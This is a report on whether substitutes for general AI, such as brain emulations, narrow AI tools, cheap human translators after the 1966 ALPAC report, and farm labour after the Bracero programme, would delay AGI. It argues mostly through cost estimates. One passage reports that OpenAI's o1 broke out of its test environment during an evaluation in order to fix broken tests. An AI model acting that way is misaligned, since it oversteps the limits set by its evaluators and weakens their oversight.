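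In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), Hanson listed reasons to want emulations sooner and reasons to want them later. The table gives most of them, including some he added from readers' comments.

| Issue | Reason to hurry | Reason to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated lives | A vast number of people would have lives worth living | Many would earn only enough to survive |
| Public debate | Serious debate may not begin until projects are visible | People would have more time to think |
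| Other disasters | A richer civilisation is harder to destroy, and no plague can infect an emulation | |
| Self-improving AI | Fast and numerous emulated people could control AI as it develops | Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control in advance |
| Competition | | It could change humanity quickly and beyond recognition |
| Death | Emulated people need never die | Copying may kill the original person |

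Hanson gave the most weight to a danger that doesn't fit the table: civilisation might collapse, or one group might seize power, while emulations were taking over. This risk depends on which of the necessary technologies comes last. If computers are ready last, emulations should start out slow and expensive and spread gradually. If scientists learn how brain cells work last, that discovery could produce a huge number of emulations at once. Hanson therefore wanted to speed up cell modelling most and brain scanning somewhat less, and he weakly favoured delaying computer hardware.

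He gave AI less weight because he thought a single machine was unlikely to suddenly take over the world. The apparent emptiness of space also suggested to him that civilisations tend to die in ways that leave nothing behind, whereas a victorious AI would presumably remain. He never lists the idea that emulations would make AI less worth building.

### What an emulation would cost

Hanson expected emulations to come well before ordinary human-level AI, which he estimated was two to four centuries away at past rates of progress. Estimates from 2026 put AI first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on AI strategy, assumes that AGI will arrive within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons optimistically estimates that a convincing emulation of a mouse brain will arrive in the 2030s and the first human one, which would cost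 tens of billions of dollars, in the late 2040s. He adds that the human one could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

To emulate a brain, scientists would need a map of its connections and a model of how its cells behave. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), mapping cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and is heading towards about $1 by 2030. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so even at $1 each the map would cost $86 billion. The memo's author thinks a newer technique, which swells the tissue until the connections are visible under ordinary microscopes, might bring this down to about $4 billion.

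A map of a brain's wiring doesn't show how its cells behave. Biologists have had such a map for the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the animal faithfully. They understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but much less about how connections change over hours and days, which is how brains learn. An emulation without those changes might behave like a person for a few minutes, but it couldn't remember instructions from the day before.

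A complete emulation would also be very expensive to run. The memo estimates that it would need as much computing power as 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip. At $2 an hour per H100, one emulated person would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. At the memo's central figure of $40,000, an emulation that thought five times as fast as a human would still cost $8,000 for each hour's worth of human work. All the AI chips the author expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulated people.

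The estimate of the number of chips may be too low. According to the memo, storing the state of every connection would take 3 to 5 petabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would take 37,500 to 62,500 of them unless someone found a way to compress the data. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations, and the author calls them less polished than the main text.

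At anything close to these prices, emulations would not affect what buyers pay for AI, because a buyer who didn't want AI would hire an ordinary person instead. If the cost of running an emulation fell as fast as chips have recently improved, with each dollar buying 49% more every year, it would take 9 to 13 years for an hour's worth of human work to fall to $200, depending on how fast the emulation ran. AI would also get cheaper during those years.

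Programmers might find shortcuts. By one estimate, a computer could do the brain's work with about a thousandth of the computation needed to simulate its cells in detail. Someone who achieved that could probably offer emulated workers for less than $200 an hour. According to the memo, even this probably wouldn't make them competitive with AI, because brains do many things that no employer needs, while developers can design an AI system for the job. Hanson is right that emulation would end AI's hardware advantage over people, but running on the same hardware won't help emulated people much if they need far more of it. The memo estimates that the chips for one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

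### Help for AI on the way to an emulation

AI developers could benefit from brain emulation research long before anybody had a complete emulation. If neuroscientists worked out how one small piece of the cortex learns, they would still be far from emulating a person, but an AI company could try the same learning rule in its next model. Benson-Tilsen argues in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that a project would do harm between roughly 5% and 95% of the way to completion, and good only if it finished. He thinks most projects would stop within that range, and he finds it implausible that the results could be kept secret for the many years the work would take. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make things worse, because the resulting system could become more capable while becoming less like a human.

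Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, expects something similar but sees it as an argument for emulation research. It suggests that if making present AI systems larger stops being cost-effective, AGI may depend on new insights that have to come from the human brain. In that case, emulation research would complement AI research until it produced a substitute for AI.

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience has so far contributed little to AI progress. (The same money would bring emulations forward by about nine days.) Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI has taken few ideas from the brain, but he thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. Both could be right, since a day is a reasonable guess for a modest addition to today's research but a poor guide to the effect of a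 project on the scale of the AI companies that was close to succeeding.

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a full emulation, but he would make an exception for mapping the brain's connections. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which smaller studies are already investigating. The parts of the brain that produce innate drives, such as the ones behind loneliness and compassion, consist of a few thousand separate groups of neurons, and biologists characterise only about ten of them a year. A complete map would help them find the important ones, which might show how to give an AI system a good disposition. Benson-Tilsen distrusts arguments for accepting slightly faster AI for the sake of alignment research, because other people have done so and he thinks the results were bad. They disagree partly because Benson-Tilsen mainly wants to delay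 AGI, while Byrnes expects it to come sooner or later and wants to prepare for it.

### When the laboratory outweighs the market

Suppose that new minds cut investment in AI to a fraction k of what it would have been, and multiply what each dollar of AI research achieves by m. Research then proceeds as if its inputs were k × m times as large, and the earlier formula for the delay becomes:

delay in years = ln(1/(k × m)) / ln(g)

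If k × m is greater than 1, AGI arrives sooner. A substitute that competes for a fifth of AI's payoff cuts investment by 9%, so it delays AGI only if it raises research productivity by less than about 10%.

Whether smarter people would slow AI development depends on how many of them join AI companies. Hanson has noted that research progress seems to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so doubling their number speeds progress by about 41%. If the supply of brilliant people doubled and AI companies hired their proportional share, investment would have to fall by more than 29% to cause any delay. In the earlier example of an analyst on $60,000, a 29% fall in pay reduces the margin on AI that does the same job by 44%. If investment falls in proportion to the payoff, work of that kind would have to make up more than two thirds of what investors expect from AI for that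 fall in pay to cause a delay.

AI companies would probably get more than a proportional share of the smarter people, because they pay well and the work appeals to them. They would get less if Benson-Tilsen is right that greater intelligence would turn people against building AGI. Emulations would take no business from AI at $8,000 for an hour's worth of work, so k stays at 1, and anything AI developers learn from emulation research brings AGI closer.

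A ban on AGI research would make smarter people more likely to help, because they could still compete with existing AI for work but couldn't legally help build its successors. The ban would be easiest to enforce in large data centres and much harder to enforce against a few geniuses with ordinary computers. Making people smarter would produce more of those geniuses.

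## Narrow AI tools as a substitute for general AI

Specialised software is already on sale, so it could compete with general AI decades before smarter children or emulated brains could. A hospital that wants its X-rays read doesn't need a system that could also run a company. If specialised programs did most of what buyers want, AGI would be worth less to its developers. A program that reads X-rays also can't do AI research, as a genius could. But its sales can help an AI company, because narrow tools and general systems often come from the same developer and sometimes run on the same model.

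### What counts as a tool

In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, Aguirre breaks AGI down into autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task, including new ones) and intelligence (competence at mental work). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that score high on all three. His "Tool AI" either lacks at least one of these properties or has it only within limits that somebody can guarantee. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is very capable but can only play Go. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Such systems can still do harm, but he compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

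He would also let people combine tools into larger systems that are both general and capable, provided that no component comes close to AGI, people can follow what the whole system is doing, and people make the important decisions. Any part that acted by itself would need a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Programmers can prove such things today only for short programs and simple properties. He hopes AI will help them do it for much larger programs, so the more powerful tools in his plan depend on a method that still has to be developed.

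The essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, claims that tools can give people almost everything they want from AI. Aguirre argues that physics and medicine already have researchers who would make excellent use of better instruments. He accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But people could still build AGI later if they learned how to make it safe, and almost everyone would then share in the benefits. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait.

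### Why the market might not be enough

A cheap tool can greatly reduce the payoff to AGI, even if the tool's seller earns very little. Suppose a program that costs $1,000 a year lets the $60,000 analyst do twice as much work. The firm now pays $61,000 for the work of two analysts, or $30,500 for one analyst's usual output. An AGI that produces that output at a running cost of $20,000 a year could earn its seller at most $10,500, down from $40,000 without the program. If the AGI could use the program too, the same output would cost $10,500, and the seller could earn up to $20,000.

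Aguirre nevertheless doesn't rely on competition from tools. He says companies want AGI because it can replace workers one for one, and wages are a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. As he describes their reasoning, people won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but an employer will pay that much to replace an employee. He may underestimate what people will pay for tools, since by 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling subscriptions at $200 a month. But governments also want AGI for military reasons, which a better program for analysts wouldn't address.

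He also asks whether the market could manage the risks of AI without governments, and answers "In short, no." A company has little reason to prevent mass surveillance, lost jobs or a dangerous concentration of power if other people suffer the consequences. A buyer choosing between a tool and an AGI would ignore most of that harm too.

He therefore wants governments to cap the total computation behind any AI model at 10^27 arithmetic operations, more than any developer had used when he wrote. A running model would be limited to 10^20 operations a second. Developers of systems that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm their product caused even if they were not careless. Narrow, weak or passive systems could qualify for ordinary liability. Regulators would also license AI systems, and the most capable would need quantitative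 guarantees of safety before anyone developed them.

Strict liability, like a substitute, reduces the profit from selling AGI. If an AGI doing the analyst's job were expected to cause $15,000 of damage a year, its seller's profit would fall from $40,000 to $25,000. With the $1,000 program also on sale, the seller would make no profit unless the AGI could use the program itself.

### AI as a collection of services

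Before Aguirre, the engineer Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have all the benefits of very advanced AI without building an artificial mind. He describes AI systems as products that perform tasks. A translation service, for example, could become far better than any human translator and still only translate. With enough such services, people could get any mental task done, including developing new services. He calls this "comprehensive AI services" and argues that an AGI agent, a single system that pursues goals on its own, would add nothing of compelling value.

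Drexler's proposal would replace AGI as a product, but it would not necessarily delay the abilities that make AGI dangerous. He expects the services together to reach a superintelligent level, and AI to speed up AI research along the way. The plan would not give safety researchers more time, so any benefit would have to come from dividing AI into separate services that people could inspect and direct one by one.

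He also expects agents that can rewrite themselves to become easier to build as they become less useful, and he lists help with building dangerous agents among the risks of AI services. This is a problem for the argument from substitutes, because the cost of AGI could fall faster than its return. In the earlier example, an AGI project costs $1 billion and is expected to return $100 billion, or 100 times its cost. If services cut the return to $5 billion and the cost to $10 million, the project would return 500 times its cost, and many more people could afford to build AGI.

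### Tools that act for themselves

The best-known objection to this approach is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. It starts from a distinction drawn by Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tools. Both tools and agents calculate the best action, but a tool displays it to the user, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps shows a driver the best route, but the driver still has to drive. Karnofsky thought that in most software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose to display the result instead of acting on it. They can just as easily make the software act on the result, in which case whoever paid to develop the tool has also paid for most of the agent.

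Branwen argues that customers will want the agent because they want results, not advice. A person who has to approve every step also slows the work down. If human checking takes a fraction h of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. For example, if a lawyer takes five minutes of a ten-minute contract check, better software can at most double the number of contracts checked. The better the software gets, the more a firm can gain by removing the lawyer.

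Human checking may not improve the result. Branwen gives the example of chess played with computer assistance. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch mistakes. Later, the computer suggested moves and people picked among them. By his account, from about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people's main remaining role was preparing openings.

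He also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. An AI system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next should learn more from the same resources. An agent can also behave like a tool by declining to act, so in principle it should never do worse than one.

This last argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also concerns ability, whereas a buyer cares about how much harm mistakes do. An agent that checks a million contracts without a lawyer and gets one disastrously wrong could be a worse purchase than a tool that checks half as many. Branwen allows that law, fear of disasters and unusual situations may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. His argument is therefore a good reason to think that tools alone won't hold back AGI, but a weaker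 objection to Aguirre's combination of tools and law.

Developers may also find it hard to keep a capable system passive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend that. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working. But the supplement also says AI companies are deliberately trying to build agents because customers want them.

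### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares two hypothetical economies between 2025 and 2045 to estimate how much an economy would give up by limiting itself to AI tools. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do any job by itself, and companies can add AI workers by buying more computing hardware. Sytsma assumes that alignment has been solved in Agent World.

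Each year's output Y is:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If there were as many agents as people and each did one person's work, output would immediately rise by 57%. Agents can also work as researchers, which makes technology improve faster. In Tool World, AI raises the productivity of human researchers by 10% to 90%, but the number of researchers still depends on the human population.

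Sytsma simulated both economies 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table also includes an economy without AI.

| Economy | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World ends up with an economy 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A few simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65% larger in 2045. Tool World did better in about 2% of the simulations, where agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

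Tools provide only about 1% of the extra output that agents do by the average figures, and about 5% at the median growth rates. Sytsma acknowledges that much of this gap follows from his definitions, because he limits Tool World by its human population and removes that limit in Agent World. In his equations, tools raise output only by helping researchers. A program that lets an ordinary analyst do twice as much work adds nothing to output in the model, although doubling every worker's productivity would also raise output by 57%. The model therefore leaves out most of what people now buy AI tools for.

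The simulations tell us more about how tempting it would be to go beyond tools. Counting only the years to 2045, Sytsma estimates that Tool World would need other advantages, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the output of 2025 to be as attractive as Agent World. The lower figure is for a very cautious decision-maker. Sytsma finds that figure surprisingly modest, since people might well give up 14 months of income to avoid a serious risk of extinction.

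A company would see the same figures differently, because it could keep some of the gain while the rest of the world bore most of the risk. Sytsma puts the lower figure at about $32 trillion for the United States. If developers could keep 5% of that, they would gain $1.6 trillion by going beyond tools. Going slightly beyond tools would bring in little of it, because in his simulations growth rises only a little until agents make up most of the research workforce. He fixes the share of output spent on computing before each simulation, so the model can't show whether good tools would lead investors to spend less on agents.

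### Where the money from coding assistants went

Aguirre gives advanced coding assistants as an example of Tool AI. GitHub Copilot, one of the first to sell widely, became generally available in June 2022. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer could accept or ignore them. The suggestions came from Codex, which OpenAI had made by training a version of GPT-3, its general language model, on computer code. Customers paid Microsoft, which owned GitHub and was already financing OpenAI.

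In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. ChatGPT, released two months earlier, was probably a bigger reason than Copilot, though nobody outside the companies can separate the two. But Microsoft clearly didn't conclude from Copilot that it could do without general AI. Claude Code, which Anthropic began selling in 2025, has a more direct connection to general AI, because it runs on Anthropic's general models and its subscribers pay the company that trains the next ones. It can also edit files, run programs and try again when something fails, so programmers now hand over whole tasks instead of approving single lines, much as Branwen expected.

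Aguirre observes that successful products bring AI developers more investment, talent and competition. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 billion on its next general model, but good coding tools make that model look less valuable, so outside investors withdraw $1 billion. If the developer earns $3 billion from coding tools and puts half of it into the model, spending on the model still rises to $10.5 billion. The extra money matters less if investors would have financed any promising model anyway, because the profits then replace their money. Even so, investors can see from the sales that customers will pay for AI.

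AI companies also use coding assistants. As with brilliant new researchers, the gain in research productivity could cancel the delay from a lower payoff. Tools might also make the arrival of agents more abrupt. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post, argues that language models that only give advice could supply later agents with a ready-made ability to plan. One possible conclusion it considers is to speed up research on agents and slow down such tools, so that agents arrive before too much of this unused ability builds up. This is nearly the opposite of Aguirre's conclusion.

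AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example of a tool that competes with AGI without financing it. DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI, paid to develop AlphaFold and then gave its predictions away. Biologists who use them have one less reason to want AGI and pay nothing toward building it. But AlphaFold does only one kind of work, and it would take many tools like it to reduce the value of AGI much.

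A legal cap on computation would stop developers from spending the profits from tools on ever larger models. *Engineering the future* predicts that they would instead make small systems better and more specialised. Those improvements could gradually defeat the cap. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at that rate, a model that needs 10^28 operations today would fit under his limit of 10^27 in two and a half years, and profits from tools would help pay for the research. He accepts that governments might have to lower the cap over time.

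## Machine translation after 1966: human translators as the cheaper alternative

In the 1960s the United States government had to decide whether to keep paying for research on machine translation, a kind of AI, when human translators could already do the same work for less. Most of that work was translating Russian science into English. Interest had grown after a 1954 demonstration in which an IBM computer translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. John Hutchins writes in *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001) that the demonstration had little scientific value but was impressive enough to attract large-scale funding.

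By 1964 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation were all funding machine translation research and wanted advice on it. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), begins by distinguishing two reasons an agency might support the research, its scientific interest and the prospect of cheaper, better or urgently needed translation. The committee thought the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical benefits, so it studied the whole market for translation and compared machine translation with the human translators already working in that market.

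### A market full of translators

The committee found far more translators than work. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal translation bureau, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. In Washington, about 500 translators had registered with the public employment service, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Some translators would work for $6 per 1,000 words or less. The average federal translator earned about $6,850 a year, while the median government scientist earned $9,000.

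Some readers could manage without translators. The committee said a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. At the committee's figure of $10 an hour for an analyst's time, those hours cost $2,000, enough to buy about 93,000 words of translation from the bureau. An analyst who read 1,000 words of Russian every working day would recover that cost, not counting the teacher's pay, in about five months.

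The trade was also small. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the whole country about $22 million. Even free machine translation could have saved the government at most $13 million a year. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

### The machines' cost, speed and quality

The committee compared costs for an imagined agency whose analysts read 11 million words of Russian a year. "Postediting" in the table means that a person corrects the machine's output.

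| Method | Yearly cost | Quality, according to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine translation with postediting | $400,000 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| The federal translation bureau | $240,000 | Fair |
| Unedited machine translation | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |

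The main government user of machine translation was the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for a postedited machine translation and $40 for one by its own translators. The bureau charged $16 per 1,000 English words, which came to $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words because the text grows by about 35% in English. By the earlier formula for the margin on AI labour, machine translation was worth $4 per 1,000 Russian words compared with the Air Force's own translators, and minus $14.40 compared with the bureau.

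The committee claimed that the bureau could do the Air Force's translations for less than half the price. That is true only if the bureau's price per English word is compared with the machine's cost per Russian word. But the machine's $36 cost left out overhead and equipment, so the real gap was probably wider than $14.40.

Unedited output cost only $7.63 per 1,000 words, so it would have saved a lot of money if readers had put up with it. The committee counted their time as a cost:

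saving = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08)

N is the number of readers, 10 is the cost in dollars of an hour of a reader's time, and the brackets give the extra hours needed to read 1,000 words of machine output. With one reader the agency would save $13.17, and with 18 it would lose money. One real agency sent most of its translations to 175 people. The committee counted all 175 as readers, although elsewhere it worried about translations that nobody read. It also assumed, based on its own experiment, that machine output took twice as long to read. Readers in another test it cites were only 21% slower, which would have moved the break-even point to more than 60 readers. But they also understood less, scoring 29% lower on physics texts than readers of human translations.

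Machine translation was also slow. The Air Force's system processed about 100,000 words a day, but documents waited for postediting and page make-up, and the average one took 109 days. By comparison, the bureau guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, had 18 Harvard students rate translated sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. Three human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and three machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72.

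The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on better human translation instead, including faster production, better glossaries and ways to measure quality. It also wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right. Pierce estimated that this would cost $2.5 million to $3 million a year. That was more than the government's average yearly spending on machine translation and related subjects, which had totaled about $20 million over roughly ten years. The committee proposed redirecting research, and its plan did not require total spending to fall.

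### How much of the decline was ALPAC's doing

Machine translation lost its funding anyway. *Machine Translation and Machine-Aided Translation* (Hutchins, 1978) reports that American research suffered immediate cuts and a loss of status, and *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) describes a "virtual elimination" of government support. How much funding fell in dollars is unclear. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) gives no budgets for the years after the 1966 report, but says substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years. Projects survived at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

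In the same article, Hutchins argues that people can exaggerate the report's effect. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Harvard's had ended in 1964. Georgetown University, for years the largest centre in the country, had received no funding after 1963. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, wrote that the sponsors had been losing faith and cutting their funding for four or five years.

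The committee's list of grants only partly supports Nelson. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It jumped to $2 million in 1964, when the Air Force's translation system came into full operation, then dropped to $680,000 in 1965. National Science Foundation grants on the list rose from about $1 million in 1962 to $1.5 million in 1964. These totals include some work that had little to do with translation. Hutchins suspects that up to two thirds of the Air Force money went to computer equipment, and he estimates that American spending on machine translation research was closer to $12–13 million than to $20 million.

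Hutchins agrees with the committee that the translations were poor and didn't seem to justify the money. But he objects that it considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and overlooked commerce and industry. He also thinks it treated machine translation unfairly. When translators tried postediting, eight found it harder than translating, eight easier, and six noticed no difference, but the report's main text quoted at length a man who had found it no faster than starting from scratch.

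Poor translations and cheaper human translators both made machine translation less worth funding, so it is hard to say which caused it to lose its funding. The committee wrote, "Perhaps our attitude might be different if there were some pressing need" for the machines, which suggests it might have tolerated poor results for longer if translators had been scarce. But the bureau had existed since 1957, and its output had grown from 38,000 pages in its first 16 months to 273,449 in the 1964 fiscal year. Much of the spending on machine translation came in those years, and the Air Force kept using its machine although the bureau was cheaper. If the cheaper alternative did affect research budgets, it took years, and perhaps happened only after a committee had added up the costs.

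### Where translators were scarce

Canada and Europe offer a rough comparison. The Canadian government's policy of using both English and French created more demand for translation than translators could meet, and the European Communities had to translate their legislation into every member's language. Both became important backers of machine translation in the 1970s. In 1976 Canada began using a system to translate weather reports, and the European Commission took up Systran, a descendant of the Georgetown work. *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992* (Pigott, 1993) covers Systran's development there.

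This is what one would expect if the price and supply of translators affected investment. The comparison is imperfect, because these governments also needed different languages and started later, with better computers. There is also evidence against this explanation. Hutchins reports that in the first years after ALPAC, research was cut back everywhere, including in countries where conditions were quite different from those in America. A surplus of American translators gave a government with a shortage no reason to stop. Those governments probably stopped because the report had persuaded people that the machines would never work.

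The shortage of American money also lasted longer than the delay it caused. The Air Force never gave up machine translation, and replaced its old system with Systran in 1970, four years after the report. A group at Grenoble that had started in 1960 kept working. Troike even thought the cut was well timed, because the existing programmes had largely exhausted the possibilities then open to them. If he was right, continued funding for the same programmes would have achieved little, and the cut delayed useful translation by much less than the decade or two for which American research was short of money. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, disagreed. He told Nelson that freely usable machine translation was four or five years away, perhaps less. But researchers had been promising it within five years since the early days of the field.

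### What people did with the time

Machine translation in 1966 could embarrass or mislead its users, but nobody thought it could cause a catastrophe. The case therefore can't show whether delaying a dangerous technology makes it safer. It does offer some evidence on whether people use a delay to prepare.

Some of the work that ALPAC encouraged would count as preparation. The government had previously had no reliable way to measure the quality of translations, and Carroll's method of rating them influenced later evaluations for years. After 1966, research also turned towards systems that people would correct or direct, and towards tools for translators. The committee had admired one such tool at a German military translation agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small test there, translators took 66% longer on average without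 the glossary, and made a third fewer errors with it. According to *History and Present State of Machine Translation*, the early researchers had almost entirely neglected the expertise of professional translators, who feared for their jobs. Building tools for translators gave researchers a reason to consult them.

The delay doesn't fully explain this, because the Mannheim project was under way before the report appeared, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. The cut also did damage that matters for safety, because people who leave a discredited field can't study its faults. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about", and that researchers in information retrieval lost interest in computational linguistics as a whole, even though ALPAC had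 wanted to protect that subject.

The delay also did not build up much of an overhang, at least in its first ten years. Computers improved a great deal, but the systems that Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Air Force were using in 1976 were still based on research that was nearly twenty years old by Troike's account. Faster computers apparently did little for translation without better ideas about how to use them.

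### One customer that was also the funder

Three federal agencies paid for most of this research and had jointly asked for advice, so a single unfavourable report could reach nearly everybody who might have financed the next project. The government was also the customer. It knew what translators cost because it was already paying them, and it kept every dollar it saved by using the bureau. An AI developer that raises money from many investors and sells to many kinds of customer is in a different position, because it can still sell to other trades if one finds a cheap substitute.

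Private funding might not have saved machine translation in 1966. J. C. R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo, an electronics company, both told the committee that they would not advise their employers to start a translation service. But when a technology has many possible funders, one may eventually have a use for it that the others lack. The Texas project closed in 1975, and three years later the German company Siemens paid to revive it.

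The machines of 1966 also differ from current AI in their cost relative to the alternatives, which matters more for the argument from substitutes. With postediting, they cost slightly less than staff translators but more than outside contractors or the bureau, so a funder interested only in savings had no reason to continue. In the earlier example of the analyst's job, the AI system is cheaper than the person, and a substitute would narrow the seller's margin without necessarily removing it. ALPAC is reasonable evidence that research can lose its funding when a cheaper alternative makes the margin negative. It is much weaker evidence of how investors respond when a margin shrinks from $40,000 to $10,000.

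## Farm workers and machines: how labour supply steers invention

The decline of machine translation is hard to interpret because the translations were both poor and expensive. Economists have clearer evidence on how invention responds to labour supply, because governments have sometimes changed the number of available workers for reasons unrelated to machines. At the end of 1964, for example, the United States stopped the Bracero programme, a series of agreements with Mexico that had let American farmers hire Mexican seasonal workers since 1942. More than four million Mexicans had come to work under the programme.

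### States that lost their pickers

The American government ended the programme to raise the pay of American farm workers. In 1966 the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, reported that this had worked, since farm wages had risen across the nation in 1965. But a Senate report of the same year recorded similar increases in dozens of states that the change hadn't affected.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used archives to find out how many Braceros each state had employed, then compared the states. The most exposed states lost about a third of their hired seasonal workers and some states lost none, so an effect on wages should show up as a difference between the two groups. They found no measurable effect on farm wages or on the employment of American farm workers. A model in which farmers keep their old machines and crops predicts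 that wages would rise, and they could reject that prediction.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Clemens and colleagues report that neither Americans, unauthorised Mexican workers nor other foreigners replaced many of the Braceros in the years immediately afterwards. Farmers instead adopted machines where they could, and elsewhere they changed what they grew. Demand for pickers fell along with supply, which would explain why wages hardly moved.

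A shortage of pickers favours machines like the tomato harvester, which brings in the same crop with fewer people. Suppose picking a field costs $10,000 by hand and $8,000 by machine, before any charge for the machine itself. The most a farmer will pay to use the machine is then $2,000. If cheaper pickers would do the job for $8,000, the machine is worth nothing to that farmer. A new fertiliser, by contrast, increases the crop, so it is worth more when there are enough people to pick the extra.

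Runsten and LeVeen argued in 1981 that cheap, plentiful Mexican labour had allowed California to postpone mechanising its fruit and vegetable farms for years. They also argued that the end of the Bracero programme gave growers a strong reason to start.

The comparison of states mainly shows that farmers adopted machines that already existed. A farmer who buys a harvester adds to the manufacturer's sales but doesn't make harvesters better. Similarly, a firm that subscribes to an existing AI model doesn't improve it. Its payments may help finance the next model, but somebody still has to decide to develop it. The argument from substitutes therefore needs evidence about invention as well as adoption.

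### Patents, crop by crop

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2023) compares patents across crops to test whether the end of the programme also led to new inventions. Some crops had depended on Braceros much more than others. According to San's 2021 manuscript, foreign workers, nearly all of them Mexican, did 55% of the seasonal work on lettuce in 1964 but only 2% on tobacco.

San searched the text of American patents on harvesting and mowing for the names of 16 crops, and assigned each patent to the crop it mentioned first. This gave him 2,563 patents by American inventors between 1948 and 1985. He then estimated the equation

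ln(expected patents) = β × foreign share × after + crop effect + year effect

Here "after" is 1 from 1965 onward and 0 before. The crop effect accounts for some crops always attracting more inventors than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect every crop at once. The coefficient β then measures how much more patenting grew in the crops that lost more workers.

San's estimate of β is 3.258, so each additional percentage point in a crop's share of foreign workers meant about 3.3% more patents a year after the programme ended. A crop whose share was one standard deviation (16.4 points) higher had 71% more patents, or nearly three extra a year for a crop that had averaged four. When San weights each patent by how often later patents cite it, the 3.3% falls to 2.3%, which suggests that the additional inventions were somewhat less influential than the others.

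The crops that depended on Braceros might have attracted more inventors anyway, for instance because they were easier to mechanise. San found no relation between a crop's foreign share and its yield, its market size or the amount of labour it needed. He also predicted each crop's dependence on Braceros from how far its growers lived from Mexico and how many Mexicans had lived nearby in 1940, neither of which should have changed the pace of invention after 1964. Using both predictors, he estimated a slightly larger effect of 4.5%. His other methods gave estimates from 1.5% to 4.9%. All but the lowest are large effects, though they come from a small number of crops.

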